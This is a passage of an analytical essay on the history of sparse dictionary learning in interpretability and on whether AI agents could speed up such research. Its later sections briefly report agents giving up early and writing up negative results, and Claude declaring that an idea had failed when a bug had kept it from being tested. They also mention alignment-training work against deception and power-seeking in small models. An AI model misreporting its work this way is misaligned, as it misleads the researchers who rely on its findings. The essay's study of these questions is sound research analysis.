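If only labour was missing, any competent team could have supplied it, and losing one team would have made little difference. A reader drew roughly this conclusion in a comment on Huben's *Comparing Anthropic's Dictionary Learning to Ours* (2023), taking the two papers as a sign that many teams were "racing for low-hanging fruit" and that "no one team is critical". The reader inferred that slowing the research would mean stopping all of them.

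The comment seems right about the last step, since each team's paper would still have come out that autumn without the other team. But both teams had started from *Toy Models*. If Anthropic had not published that paper, outside researchers would probably have started later, even with no one trying to stop them.

A shortage of labour is also a poor explanation for why the method didn't take hold in 2021. Plenty of people were studying transformers then, and Yun and colleagues cite a survey of what researchers had learned about BERT, but most of the effort went into probing. Computing power can't have been the obstacle for everyone either, since two of Yun's co-authors, Yubei Chen and Yann LeCun, worked at Facebook AI Research. Yun and colleagues released their code and suggested trying the method on image networks. The blogger credwood wanted to continue the work but lacked a graphics card,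 while many researchers who had one worked on other things. Readers could easily connect the paper to earlier work on word vectors, so it wasn't premature in Stent's sense, but they had no particular reason to think its method was the right way to analyse a transformer.

### A reason to look for more features than neurons

The second explanation is that the superposition hypothesis supplied that reason. If so, we would expect people who had the right tools but not the hypothesis to have used them differently, and people who had read about the hypothesis to have adopted the method quickly.

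The work of Yun and colleagues is a good test of the first prediction. They had a solver, a transformer and plenty of data, but their dictionary almost certainly had fewer directions than dimensions. This was sensible for a visualisation tool, because a shorter list is easier to browse, but it would be a mistake for someone who believes the network has more features than dimensions, since a dictionary that small has to merge features or leave them out.

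Conjecture's report begins by arguing that many of the best-known methods for extracting features find at most as many directions as there are dimensions, so a network in superposition needs a different method, and sparse coding is the obvious candidate. Bricken and colleagues also stress that making the problem overcomplete, with more directions than dimensions, is an important step, though it may sound trivial. It means recovering a long vector from a much shorter one, and they call it "kind of miraculous" that this is possible.

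The hypothesis also gave researchers a reason to persist. Conjecture's first dictionaries for a language model did not match one another, and the researchers openly considered whether to continue. Without a theory of what they should find, they could reasonably have concluded that the model had no such features. Instead, they listed seven possible causes of the mismatch, most of which they could fix or test. This list later led them to suspect that the autoencoders were undertrained.

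The superposition hypothesis left open which algorithm to use. Anthropic had the hypothesis before the other groups discussed here, but its researchers still spent what they call a significant amount of time trying to build models without superposition. They also tried several classic dictionary learning methods before settling on the autoencoder. Conjecture's team had doubted that an autoencoder would find the true features.

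Once people had a reason to ask the question, they soon got past these doubts. Conjecture answered it for artificial data within three months of *Toy Models*. The experiment was small, and it required someone willing to run it more than it required a second insight. A commenter on Conjecture's report wrote that they and their colleagues had been working on similar things, and could use the loss to tell when a dictionary was the right size for artificial data, but not yet for real data. Several people were therefore close to the same result in December 2022.

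The hypothesis also wasn't strictly necessary for using an overcomplete dictionary. Faruqui and colleagues had used one on word vectors in 2015, and Berend had used one on BERT in 2020. Somebody who kept enlarging a dictionary for a transformer could have arrived at the 2023 method by trial and error. The hypothesis best explains why people went directly to that method, but they might eventually have found it without the hypothesis.

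### Whether the reason was new

Much of the reasoning was older than *Toy Models*. Bricken and colleagues refer to a "long-standing hypothesis" that many of the hidden variables behind natural data are sparse, so only a few matter at any one moment. Arora and colleagues had also argued that word vectors are sums of sense vectors, and had looked for 2,000 directions in 300 dimensions. Their paper may have given readers the rationale by 2016.

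But their argument is about a word vector that stays the same in every context. A transformer computes a new vector each time a word appears, so in the vector for "tie" in a football report, there should be little mixing of senses to undo. By this argument alone, dictionary learning should become less useful in a transformer's later layers.

Under superposition, even when the sense of "tie" is settled, the vector may also have to represent that the word is a noun, that the text is British, that a score is likely to follow, and anything else that helps predict the next word. Only a few such properties apply to any one occurrence, but across all text there may be far more of them than the vector has dimensions. Unlike the argument about word senses, this gives a reason to decompose a transformer's activations at every layer, with a large dictionary.

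The BERT paper is again the nearest thing to a test. Yun and colleagues had read Arora and colleagues, began from a similar picture of a word as a sum of meanings, and first showed how BERT separates the senses of "left". In the later layers they went well beyond word senses, but they still didn't use a dictionary large enough to look for more features than dimensions. One case can't prove much, especially since Arora and colleagues had used an overcomplete dictionary in their work on word senses, but it suggests that the older argument left out what transformer researchers needed. The rationale was mostly new for transformers, although it was already old for word embeddings.

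### Models to explain and ways to explain them

The third explanation is that interpretability had to wait for a need and for practical means. The need did change between 2015 and 2023. Most of the early researchers wanted sparse word vectors as inputs to other programs. That motive weakened just as transformers gave the method something new to analyse, because people who could train a transformer on raw text and adapt it to a task had much less use for inputs that a person could read. Elhage and colleagues wanted to check models for dangerous features, but few people shared that motive in 2021. The lack of a motive explains why the many researchers working on BERT left the method alone, a part of the gap that the supply of labour can't explain.

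Researchers did not have to wait for a more capable model. The version of BERT that Yun and colleagues used in 2021 has about 110 million parameters, which makes it larger than the one-layer transformer that Anthropic used two years later. Huben estimates that Anthropic's model had about 13 million parameters, of which only about 200,000 lay outside the tables that convert between tokens and vectors. Pythia-70M had 19 million outside those tables. ChatGPT appeared two weeks before Conjecture's report, too late to have prompted it, although the attention that followed may have helped to pay for some of the hiring in 2023.

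Bricken and colleagues chose a small model because they expected it to have fewer true features, which smaller dictionaries might cover. Smaller dictionaries take less compute to train, so the team could try many settings quickly. They could also train the model on far more text than usual, which they thought might give cleaner features. These advantages did not depend on progress in language models after 2021.

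#### Automated scoring

Capable language models did matter for interpreting features. Cunningham and colleagues and Anthropic both adopted the scoring method that Bills and colleagues at OpenAI published in May 2023. Cunningham and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to describe features and predict their activity, while Anthropic used Claude 2. Anthropic also gave Claude a feature's description and asked whether the feature would make a particular token more likely to come next. This tested the feature's effect on the output, which a list of the texts that activate it can't do. Probably no model available in early 2021 could have done these tasks well.

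Automated scoring came too late to explain the discovery. Conjecture had recovered features from artificial data five months before OpenAI published its scoring method, and in April 2023 Sharkey, Braun and Millidge were labelling a random sample of 31 directions without it. Automated scoring did help produce the comparison with other methods. The report that sparse coding beat its alternatives came out in July, about two months after OpenAI's method.

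People could have made that comparison by hand, at some expense. In 2017, Subramanian and colleagues collected 5,400 answers from crowdworkers, asking three people about each of 300 coordinates in six sets of vectors. Scoring 150 features from each of five methods in the same way would take 2,250 answers for one layer. Scoring whole dictionaries would take far more. Anthropic's main dictionary alone would need about 12,300 answers, and the company published features from 90 dictionaries. Automated scoring made it practical to check features in bulk and to check them again after every change. That could explain why the method spread quickly in the second half of 2023, but someone with a modest budget for crowdworkers could have produced the first convincing evidence in 2021.

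#### Billions of activations

The amount of data also mattered. Bricken and colleagues, who write that "scale really matters", found a feature for Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the tokens in their data. At that rate, training on 10 million tokens, the figure Huben gives for his own team, would include about 13,000 Arabic tokens, while training on 8 billion would include about 10 million. Either number may be enough to learn the feature, but something a thousand times rarer would appear about 13 times in the smaller run and about 10,000 times in the larger one.

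A shortage of activations can't explain why nobody tried a larger dictionary on BERT. Huben's team found readable features with 10 million tokens, and Yun and colleagues had already processed four times as many vectors in 2021. Vectors from different layers of one text overlap in content, so this comparison somewhat overstates how much data the earlier study had.

In October 2023, after the autoencoder had worked on a small model, Anthropic presented much of the remaining agenda as a matter of engineering and scaling. A year earlier it had been pursuing three different routes, one of which turned out to be a dead end, and its researchers couldn't have chosen between them through engineering alone. The statement supports the labour explanation for the work that followed, provided that the method held up on large models, which nobody had yet shown.

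#### Rough results, published early

Conjecture's researchers posted their toy results before they understood the language model. They left out the code to save time, so that others could start extracting features as soon as possible. Critics had faulted the company's policy of publishing quick, scrappy results, which Sharkey thought was undeserved. He later argued that the outcome partly vindicated the policy, because two teams had been able to explore complementary directions in parallel. He was defending his own decision, but events largely support his argument in the case of the preprint. Cunningham and Riggs replicated the report in public and, with Sharkey's help, turned an inconclusive result on a language model into a full paper in nine months.

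Anthropic's paper set off similar work. The post *Open Source Replication & Commentary on Anthropic’s Dictionary Learning Paper* gave newcomers a working example to start from. It came with trained autoencoders, a tutorial for loading them, and training code that its author called scrappy.

Yun and colleagues had shared their code just as openly, so openness alone was not enough for the method to take hold. Openness worked in 2023 because readers already believed in superposition and were looking for a way to undo it. Sharing drafts and early results also makes independent discoveries harder to identify. Bricken read Conjecture's report before it was published, so any similar result he reached afterward could not be assumed to be independent.

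### How the explanations fare on each part

The three components of the idea have different histories, and no explanation does well on all of them.

| What needs explaining | Shortage of labour | Missing insight | Missing need and means |
|---|---|---|---|
| The gap from 2021 to 2022 | Weak: the experiment was cheap and many people studied BERT | Strong: researchers had no reason to want a larger dictionary | Partial: the old motive had faded and few people had the new one |
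| The decomposition | Strong: several groups applied standard tools and found readable parts | Weak: they did so without superposition | Partial: their motives differed, and most had the means |
| The rationale | Weak: years of work on transformers hadn't produced it | Strong, though Arora and colleagues had part of it | Partial: concern about safety led Elhage and colleagues to the question |
| The cheap encoder | Strong: people reached it in 2017 and again in 2022 | Weak: superposition didn't single it out | Partial: large experiments made it more attractive |

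The encoder seems the component most likely to have depended on available resources, because the alternative, a solver, has to work on every vector separately. A rough calculation suggests that using a solver would have been slow but possible. Yun and colleagues processed 20 million vectors a day on their graphics card. At that rate, 8 billion vectors would take 400 days. Anthropic's main dictionary, with 4,096 directions in 512 dimensions, contains about five times as many numbers as the BERT dictionary, so the run would take about 2,000 days if computing time grows in proportion. A hundred such cards would finish in three weeks. A well-funded company could have done that once, and could have cut the time by two-thirds if it stopped the solver once it had converged. It could hardly have repeated the run for dozens of dictionaries, some of them 32 times as large.

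The encoder's main advantage may have been better features rather than speed. In the discussion under Huben's comparison, one of his co-authors wrote that Anthropic had found dictionaries made with FISTA worse than sparse autoencoders, even though FISTA reconstructs more accurately at the same sparsity. If that is right, a team with unlimited computing power and no interest in autoencoders might have got worse features and given up. The choice of encoder would then have mattered for more than speed, but it still wouldn't have required rare knowledge, because the autoencoder was one of the simplest things to try next.

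### Losing a team and losing *Toy Models*

Sharkey estimates that Conjecture's report probably sped up the "Anthropic/superposition" research programme by between 0.1 and 4 months, which he called a win.

The low end is plausible if Anthropic was already close. Its researchers were exploring dictionary learning, Bricken had trained wide, sparse autoencoders for another purpose, and other people were testing similar methods. The high end is plausible if the report led them to concentrate on the autoencoder sooner, or if the outside replications would have started much later without it. Sharkey had a stake in the answer and didn't explain how he arrived at the range. He also left out the possibility that the report slowed some people down. It contained a mistaken loss that made the settings harder to find, and a very tentative figure of more than 100,000 features, which made the method seem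 to need a lot of compute. He regrets both, and at least one of them probably delayed someone.

The sparse autoencoder would also have appeared in 2023 without either one of the other teams. Without Cunningham and colleagues, Anthropic would still have published in October, although the field would have waited longer for evidence from models with several layers. Cunningham and colleagues' preprint was already public by then, so the field would have had the method even if Anthropic had not published. It would have lacked the most detailed evidence that features do what their labels suggest, and perhaps some of the money and attention that came with Anthropic's name.

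These estimates assume that *Toy Models* had already come out. Without it, Conjecture would not have had its stated reason for starting, the preprint would have had no report to build on, and Anthropic would not have had its list of three strategies. Independent component analysis, codebook features and the factorisation of vision models didn't depend on superposition, so researchers in 2023 would still have known that networks contain readable directions, but they would have had much less reason to look for more directions than dimensions.

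It is hard to say how long the gap would have lasted. Six years passed between the preprint by Arora and colleagues and *Toy Models*, and the BERT paper had led to no larger dictionary for interpretability in the 17 months before *Toy Models*. But the field was growing, polysemantic neurons were an obvious puzzle, and trial and error with larger dictionaries might have worked. Without *Toy Models*, its authors would probably have published the hypothesis in some other form. If they had never taken up the question, a delay of a year or more seems likely, and several years would not be surprising. If they had only published later, the delay might have been little longer than the postponement.

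Sharkey's estimate therefore can't support the commenter's broader claim that no team was critical. It considers the absence of only one of several groups that had read the same argument, and he says even that group may have saved the others four months.

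## What the case implies for AI systems doing interpretability research

If more researchers would have produced the sparse autoencoder sooner, then AI agents might speed up whatever interpretability is waiting for now. The argument has three premises:

1. The main advances in interpretability were waiting for someone to do the work.
2. AI agents can do that work cheaply.
3. A thousand agents are worth something like a thousand extra researchers, rather than one researcher repeating the same attempt a thousand times.

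Someone who thinks the main advances needed rare insights will reject the first premise and expect agents to speed up only the work that follows each insight.

About 17 months passed between the BERT dictionary and *Toy Models*, and nearly 13 more before Anthropic published its own dictionaries, or 30 in all. How much time AI agents could have saved depends on how much of that period was spent waiting for labour. If all of it was, agents working ten times as fast would have cut it to three months. If only the last 13 months were, they would have cut it to about 18 months, making the whole process only 1.6 times as fast. The second estimate is probably closer, because the encoder was mostly a matter of labour, while the rationale seems to have needed an insight.

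Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) makes the general case that AI systems are speeding up AI development. Its evidence includes a benchmark on which a model must reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. Systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and nearly always fifteen months later. But The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck inside the company, as one would expect if agents speed up only part of the work.

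Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, doubt that agents can get through the harder parts of research, such as choosing hypotheses, deciding what evidence would settle a question, and recognising when to start over, by repeatedly improving a score. *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data* (2026) makes a more theoretical version of this argument. It argues that discoveries often begin as bold guesses and lie on a small frontier of conjectures, with a vast number of false ones beyond it. Even on that frontier, discoveries are mixed with hallucinations, so a model that can produce the right guess still needs some way to recognise it.

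### Agents improving sparse autoencoders

Chanin's *letting claude do autonomous research to improve saes* (2026) describes a small experiment, the closest one to this history, in which Claude Opus 4.6 ran overnight with instructions to design a better sparse autoencoder. The agent worked on artificial data with about 16,000 known features, so it could score each design against the right answer. The best design Chanin's team had tested, a Matryoshka autoencoder, had an F1 score of 0.88, while a supervised classifier reached 0.97. By morning the agent's best design scored 0.95, and within another day, with occasional suggestions, the agent matched the classifier.

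Many of the improvements came from Chanin's suggestions or existing code, but the agent based one on a 2010 paper it had found online. The paper describes LISTA, a network trained to approximate a few steps of the iterative solver ISTA. The agent turned this method into an encoder that makes the usual single pass, runs again on whatever the reconstruction missed, and adds a fraction of the result to the coefficients. In the earlier example with three directions at 120°, a second pass at full step size would raise the two coefficients from ½ to ¾, closer to the true value of 1. Chanin had never heard of LISTA, but thought the idea would be obvious to an expert in both sparse autoencoders and classical dictionary learning.

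In 2022, an agent searching the literature might well have found the 2017 autoencoder for Conjecture's team in a day, if someone had asked it for a way to recover more directions than dimensions. The LISTA result was less of a rediscovery. A commenter on Chanin's post recalled that people in the field were already discussing classical algorithms in 2024 and had used FISTA themselves before attention moved elsewhere, which suggests they lacked labour more than insight.

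Chanin could not show that the new encoder helps on real language models. The step size that worked on artificial data seemed to fail on them, and with smaller steps any benefit was hard to distinguish from noise. Properly testing one change can cost more than $1,000 in computing. Chanin also acknowledged that some of the original gain may have been luck. If an agent tries 100 useless changes, and chance moves each score by about 0.01, the best will look like an improvement of about 0.025.

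Other experiments test whether agents can use a finished dictionary. *SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) gave ten agents 20 concepts, such as Portuguese text or tax filing, and had them find the best match for each among 131,072 features of a Google model. The agents wrote their own test texts, including near misses such as English text about Portuguese. The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for expert-selected features. Agents nearly matched the experts at finding features that respond to the right text (92.9 against 98.9) but were much worse at finding features that make the model produce it (31.5 against 57.8). They also often misread their own measurements.

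Using many more agents to write explanations may not help much if the dictionary itself is the problem. In *automating interpretability with agents 2*, an agent's explanations of features scored 82%, about the same as the 84% for a standard automated pipeline, while human experts scored 58%. According to the post, this is weak evidence that the features limit the score. If so, someone would have to find better features to raise it much.

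### What agents can do with a benchmark

The strongest evidence for the second premise comes from alignment training. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had teams of five Claude Opus 4.8 agents work on ten known faults in small language models, including deception and sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong). For up to 48 hours, the agents read the literature, proposed training methods and tested each with about 30 minutes of training on one processor. They could see their scores on three to five benchmarks per fault, but not the test questions.

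For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues measured how much of the gap to a perfect score a method closed, then took the geometric mean:

$$\text{score} = \left( \prod_{b=1}^{B} \frac{s_b - s_b^0}{1 - s_b^0} \right)^{1/B},$$

where $s_b^0$ is the model's result before training and $s_b$ the result after. A method that closes 64% of the gap on one benchmark and 16% on another scores 32%. One that closes 80% on the first and nothing on the second has the same ordinary average but scores zero, so an agent can't succeed by improving only one benchmark.

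The agents improved the score for all ten faults, and their best methods also worked on a benchmark they had never been told about. Chen and colleagues then collected 30 ideas from 28 researchers, who averaged 2.5 years in AI safety and had up to eight hours each. The ideas covered seven of the faults, and the agents beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. The comparison favours the agents, because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts. But the agents are cheap enough to make that many attempts. Five agents cost $960 for 48 hours, at about $4 an hour each and excluding the processors, while one researcher cost $1,200 for eight hours.

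These agents had benchmarks that someone else had built, and part of the sparse autoencoder problem had one too. Conjecture's artificial data had known features and a score for recovering them, so an agent could have found the right penalty by trial and error, and perhaps noticed the mistaken division in the loss. Even in 2023, Anthropic had found no satisfactory single score for real models. Before *Toy Models*, researchers also had no obvious reason to build artificial data with more features than dimensions. Labour could have improved the encoder quickly once someone had set up that test, but setting it up depended on the rationale.

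### How many independent attempts

Differences in researchers' training and taste helped here, since groups came to related ideas from linguistics, image classification and neuroscience. Copies of one model have the same training, so they may all miss the same ideas.

If an agent has a 1% chance of finding a given idea on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, there is a 99% chance that at least one of 500 attempts will succeed. If the agent instead has a 20% chance per attempt for one idea in 20 and no chance for the rest, the average is still 1%, but 500 attempts will find only 5% of the ideas. Both cases would get the same score on a benchmark that reports only average success per attempt.

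Chen and colleagues' agents tended to agree. They proposed 1,601 methods in all, but 98% of those for sycophancy trained the model on its own answers that didn't give in to the user. For power-seeking, 95% used preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The agents also shared a literature survey and could read one another's results, which counts as a common source by the standard applied to the human groups. Their agreement therefore can't be attributed entirely to shared blind spots.

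Some of this narrowness seems easy to reduce. When the researchers accepted only methods that a language model rated as sufficiently novel, the winning method's novelty score rose from 39 to 64 for sycophancy and from 42 to 66 for power seeking. Human ideas scored 36 and 41, respectively. The more novel method did much better than the usual one in an open-ended audit of power seeking, but worse in one of sycophancy. Starting runs from human ideas brought no improvement. On problems like these, the agents' ideas were not obviously less varied than people's, although a language model's novelty scores may be a poor guide to what a field is missing.

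Two weeks before Chanin's experiment, a commenter had independently given the same artificial data to a group of Claude agents, which reached 0.989 with a different method. After a first pass, their method checks whether each active unit is still needed given the others. With the earlier features A = (1, 0) and B = (0.6, 0.8), and only B active at strength 1, a tied encoder gives 0.6 for A and 1 for B. The reconstruction is then (1.2, 0.8), which overshoots by (0.6, 0). B alone reconstructs the input exactly, so the method sets A to zero and keeps B.

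The two sets of agents found different algorithms, so runs of similar models don't always produce the same answer. But both methods correct the encoder's first estimate, and both came from Claude models working on the same benchmark. Their agreement is therefore much weaker evidence that the approach is right than agreement between two groups with different backgrounds would be.

### When the question is open

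Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on research tasks that had no score to improve. They took the research questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, and gave each to Claude Opus 4.8 with six days, $3,000 of model use and separate credits for experiments. One question was about the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about how to detect a change in the kind of data. The original authors reviewed the agents' papers and rejected both, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

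The agents did all the engineering, including hundreds of experiments, which most of the surveyed collaborators had not expected. Their initial hypotheses were also similar to the authors'. They failed mainly in deciding what to do with those hypotheses. The agents tested them on small, hand-picked or artificial datasets, gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours, and wrote up negative results. One agent had planned to spend about 42 hours comparing methods but settled on one after five. When an automated reviewer criticised the work, the agents mostly added caveats, and they finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

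This would have mattered in December 2022, when Conjecture's dictionaries for a language model did not match one another. The team looked for faults in its own experiment. An agent that behaved like those in the study might instead have reported that the features of toy models do not exist in real ones. Chanin saw a small version of this mistake when Claude declared that an idea had failed, although a bug had kept the code from testing it.

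Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. A repeat of one question with GPT-5.6 Sol had similar problems, and Kirgis and colleagues plan to test newer models, including Claude Opus 5. At least in this study, the AI showed less persistence and less sense of what counts as a fair test than ability to come up with reasonable first ideas, but both may improve quickly with better models.

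### What the measure of AI-led research covers

In September 2026 Anthropic published a measure of how much of its AI research Claude does, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. As Raj reports in *AI is now building AI*, the scale runs from level 0, with no AI involvement, to level 5, where AI works with no human in the loop. By August, Claude was "leading" 26% of the work, up from under 1% in February. "Leading" is level 4, where the system completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. More than 90% of the work was at level 3 or above, and no measured area was at level 5.

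These figures support the second premise, because they suggest that agents already do a lot of research work at one company. They can't settle the first premise, because a person who asks Claude to fit an overcomplete dictionary to a transformer's activations, and gets a good one back, may be supervising work that Claude leads even though the person supplied the important idea in the prompt. The measure also doesn't show how much sooner results arrive.

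Outside evidence on that is limited. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined Anthropic's work in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, and METR writes that much of this evidence was open to several interpretations. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, had already judged in *When AI Builds AI* (January 2026) that existing evidence was not enough to forecast where automated AI research is heading.

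### Asking a model that doesn't know the answer

A more direct test would give the original problem to a capable model that had never read about the solution. Researchers could test whether a model trained only on text from before 2015 would arrive at the decomposition by showing it word vectors and asking how to find their parts. They could also give a transformer's activations and a description of polysemantic neurons to a model whose training text ended in August 2022. If that model proposed looking for more directions than dimensions, and explained why, it would have reached much of the rationale without *Toy Models*.

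The testers would have to limit how many techniques a model can propose. Sparse coding was in textbooks well before 2015, so a model that lists 200 techniques will probably include it. Naming it among the first five would be much better evidence that the model recognised which old method mattered.

Current models can't take this test because their training data almost certainly include the 2023 papers and much of the work that followed. A prompt could instruct a model to ignore that work. *Can LLMs Be Constrained to the Past?* (2026) examines prompts of this kind, including one that tells the model its memory ends on 31 December of a chosen year. But training data showing that the method works may still steer a model toward it, even if the model avoids the words "sparse autoencoder". The instruction may also suppress an idea the model would otherwise have produced, so a failure wouldn't show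 that the model was incapable of the discovery.

Training a model on old text avoids this problem if nothing newer gets in. *A Language Model from 1913* (2026) describes checks for such leaks using 2,344 events between 1700 and 2025. If a model correctly recalls an event from after its cutoff, its training data probably includes later text. These checks cover what a model knows, so testing whether it can rediscover a method would be a separate step. For a 2022 cutoff, developers would also have to avoid training the model on the outputs of newer models, which could contain the answer. And if the resulting model were much weaker than today's agents, its failure would be weak evidence about what those agents can do.

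Nobody seems to have published such a test for sparse dictionaries. The nearest result was accidental, and the interpretability company Goodfire describes it in *you and your research agent*. Its researchers gave an agent a genomics model, a sparse autoencoder and the genome of the bacterium *E. coli*, and asked for interesting features. The agent found one linked to ribosomal RNA, part of the cell's protein-making machinery, that people had already reported in the genomics model's preprint. The agent rediscovered this finding using a method the researchers had given it, and the account doesn't rule out that the agent's model was trained on the preprint.

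Kirgis and colleagues' design can be used to run the test on current models, because the answer to an unpublished question can't be in their training data. Before publishing a new method, an interpretability team could give an agent only the problem that led to it and see whether the agent proposes the method and tests it fairly. The team would have to choose the problem before knowing how the agent would do, and repeat the test with many problems, including some that took people years to solve.
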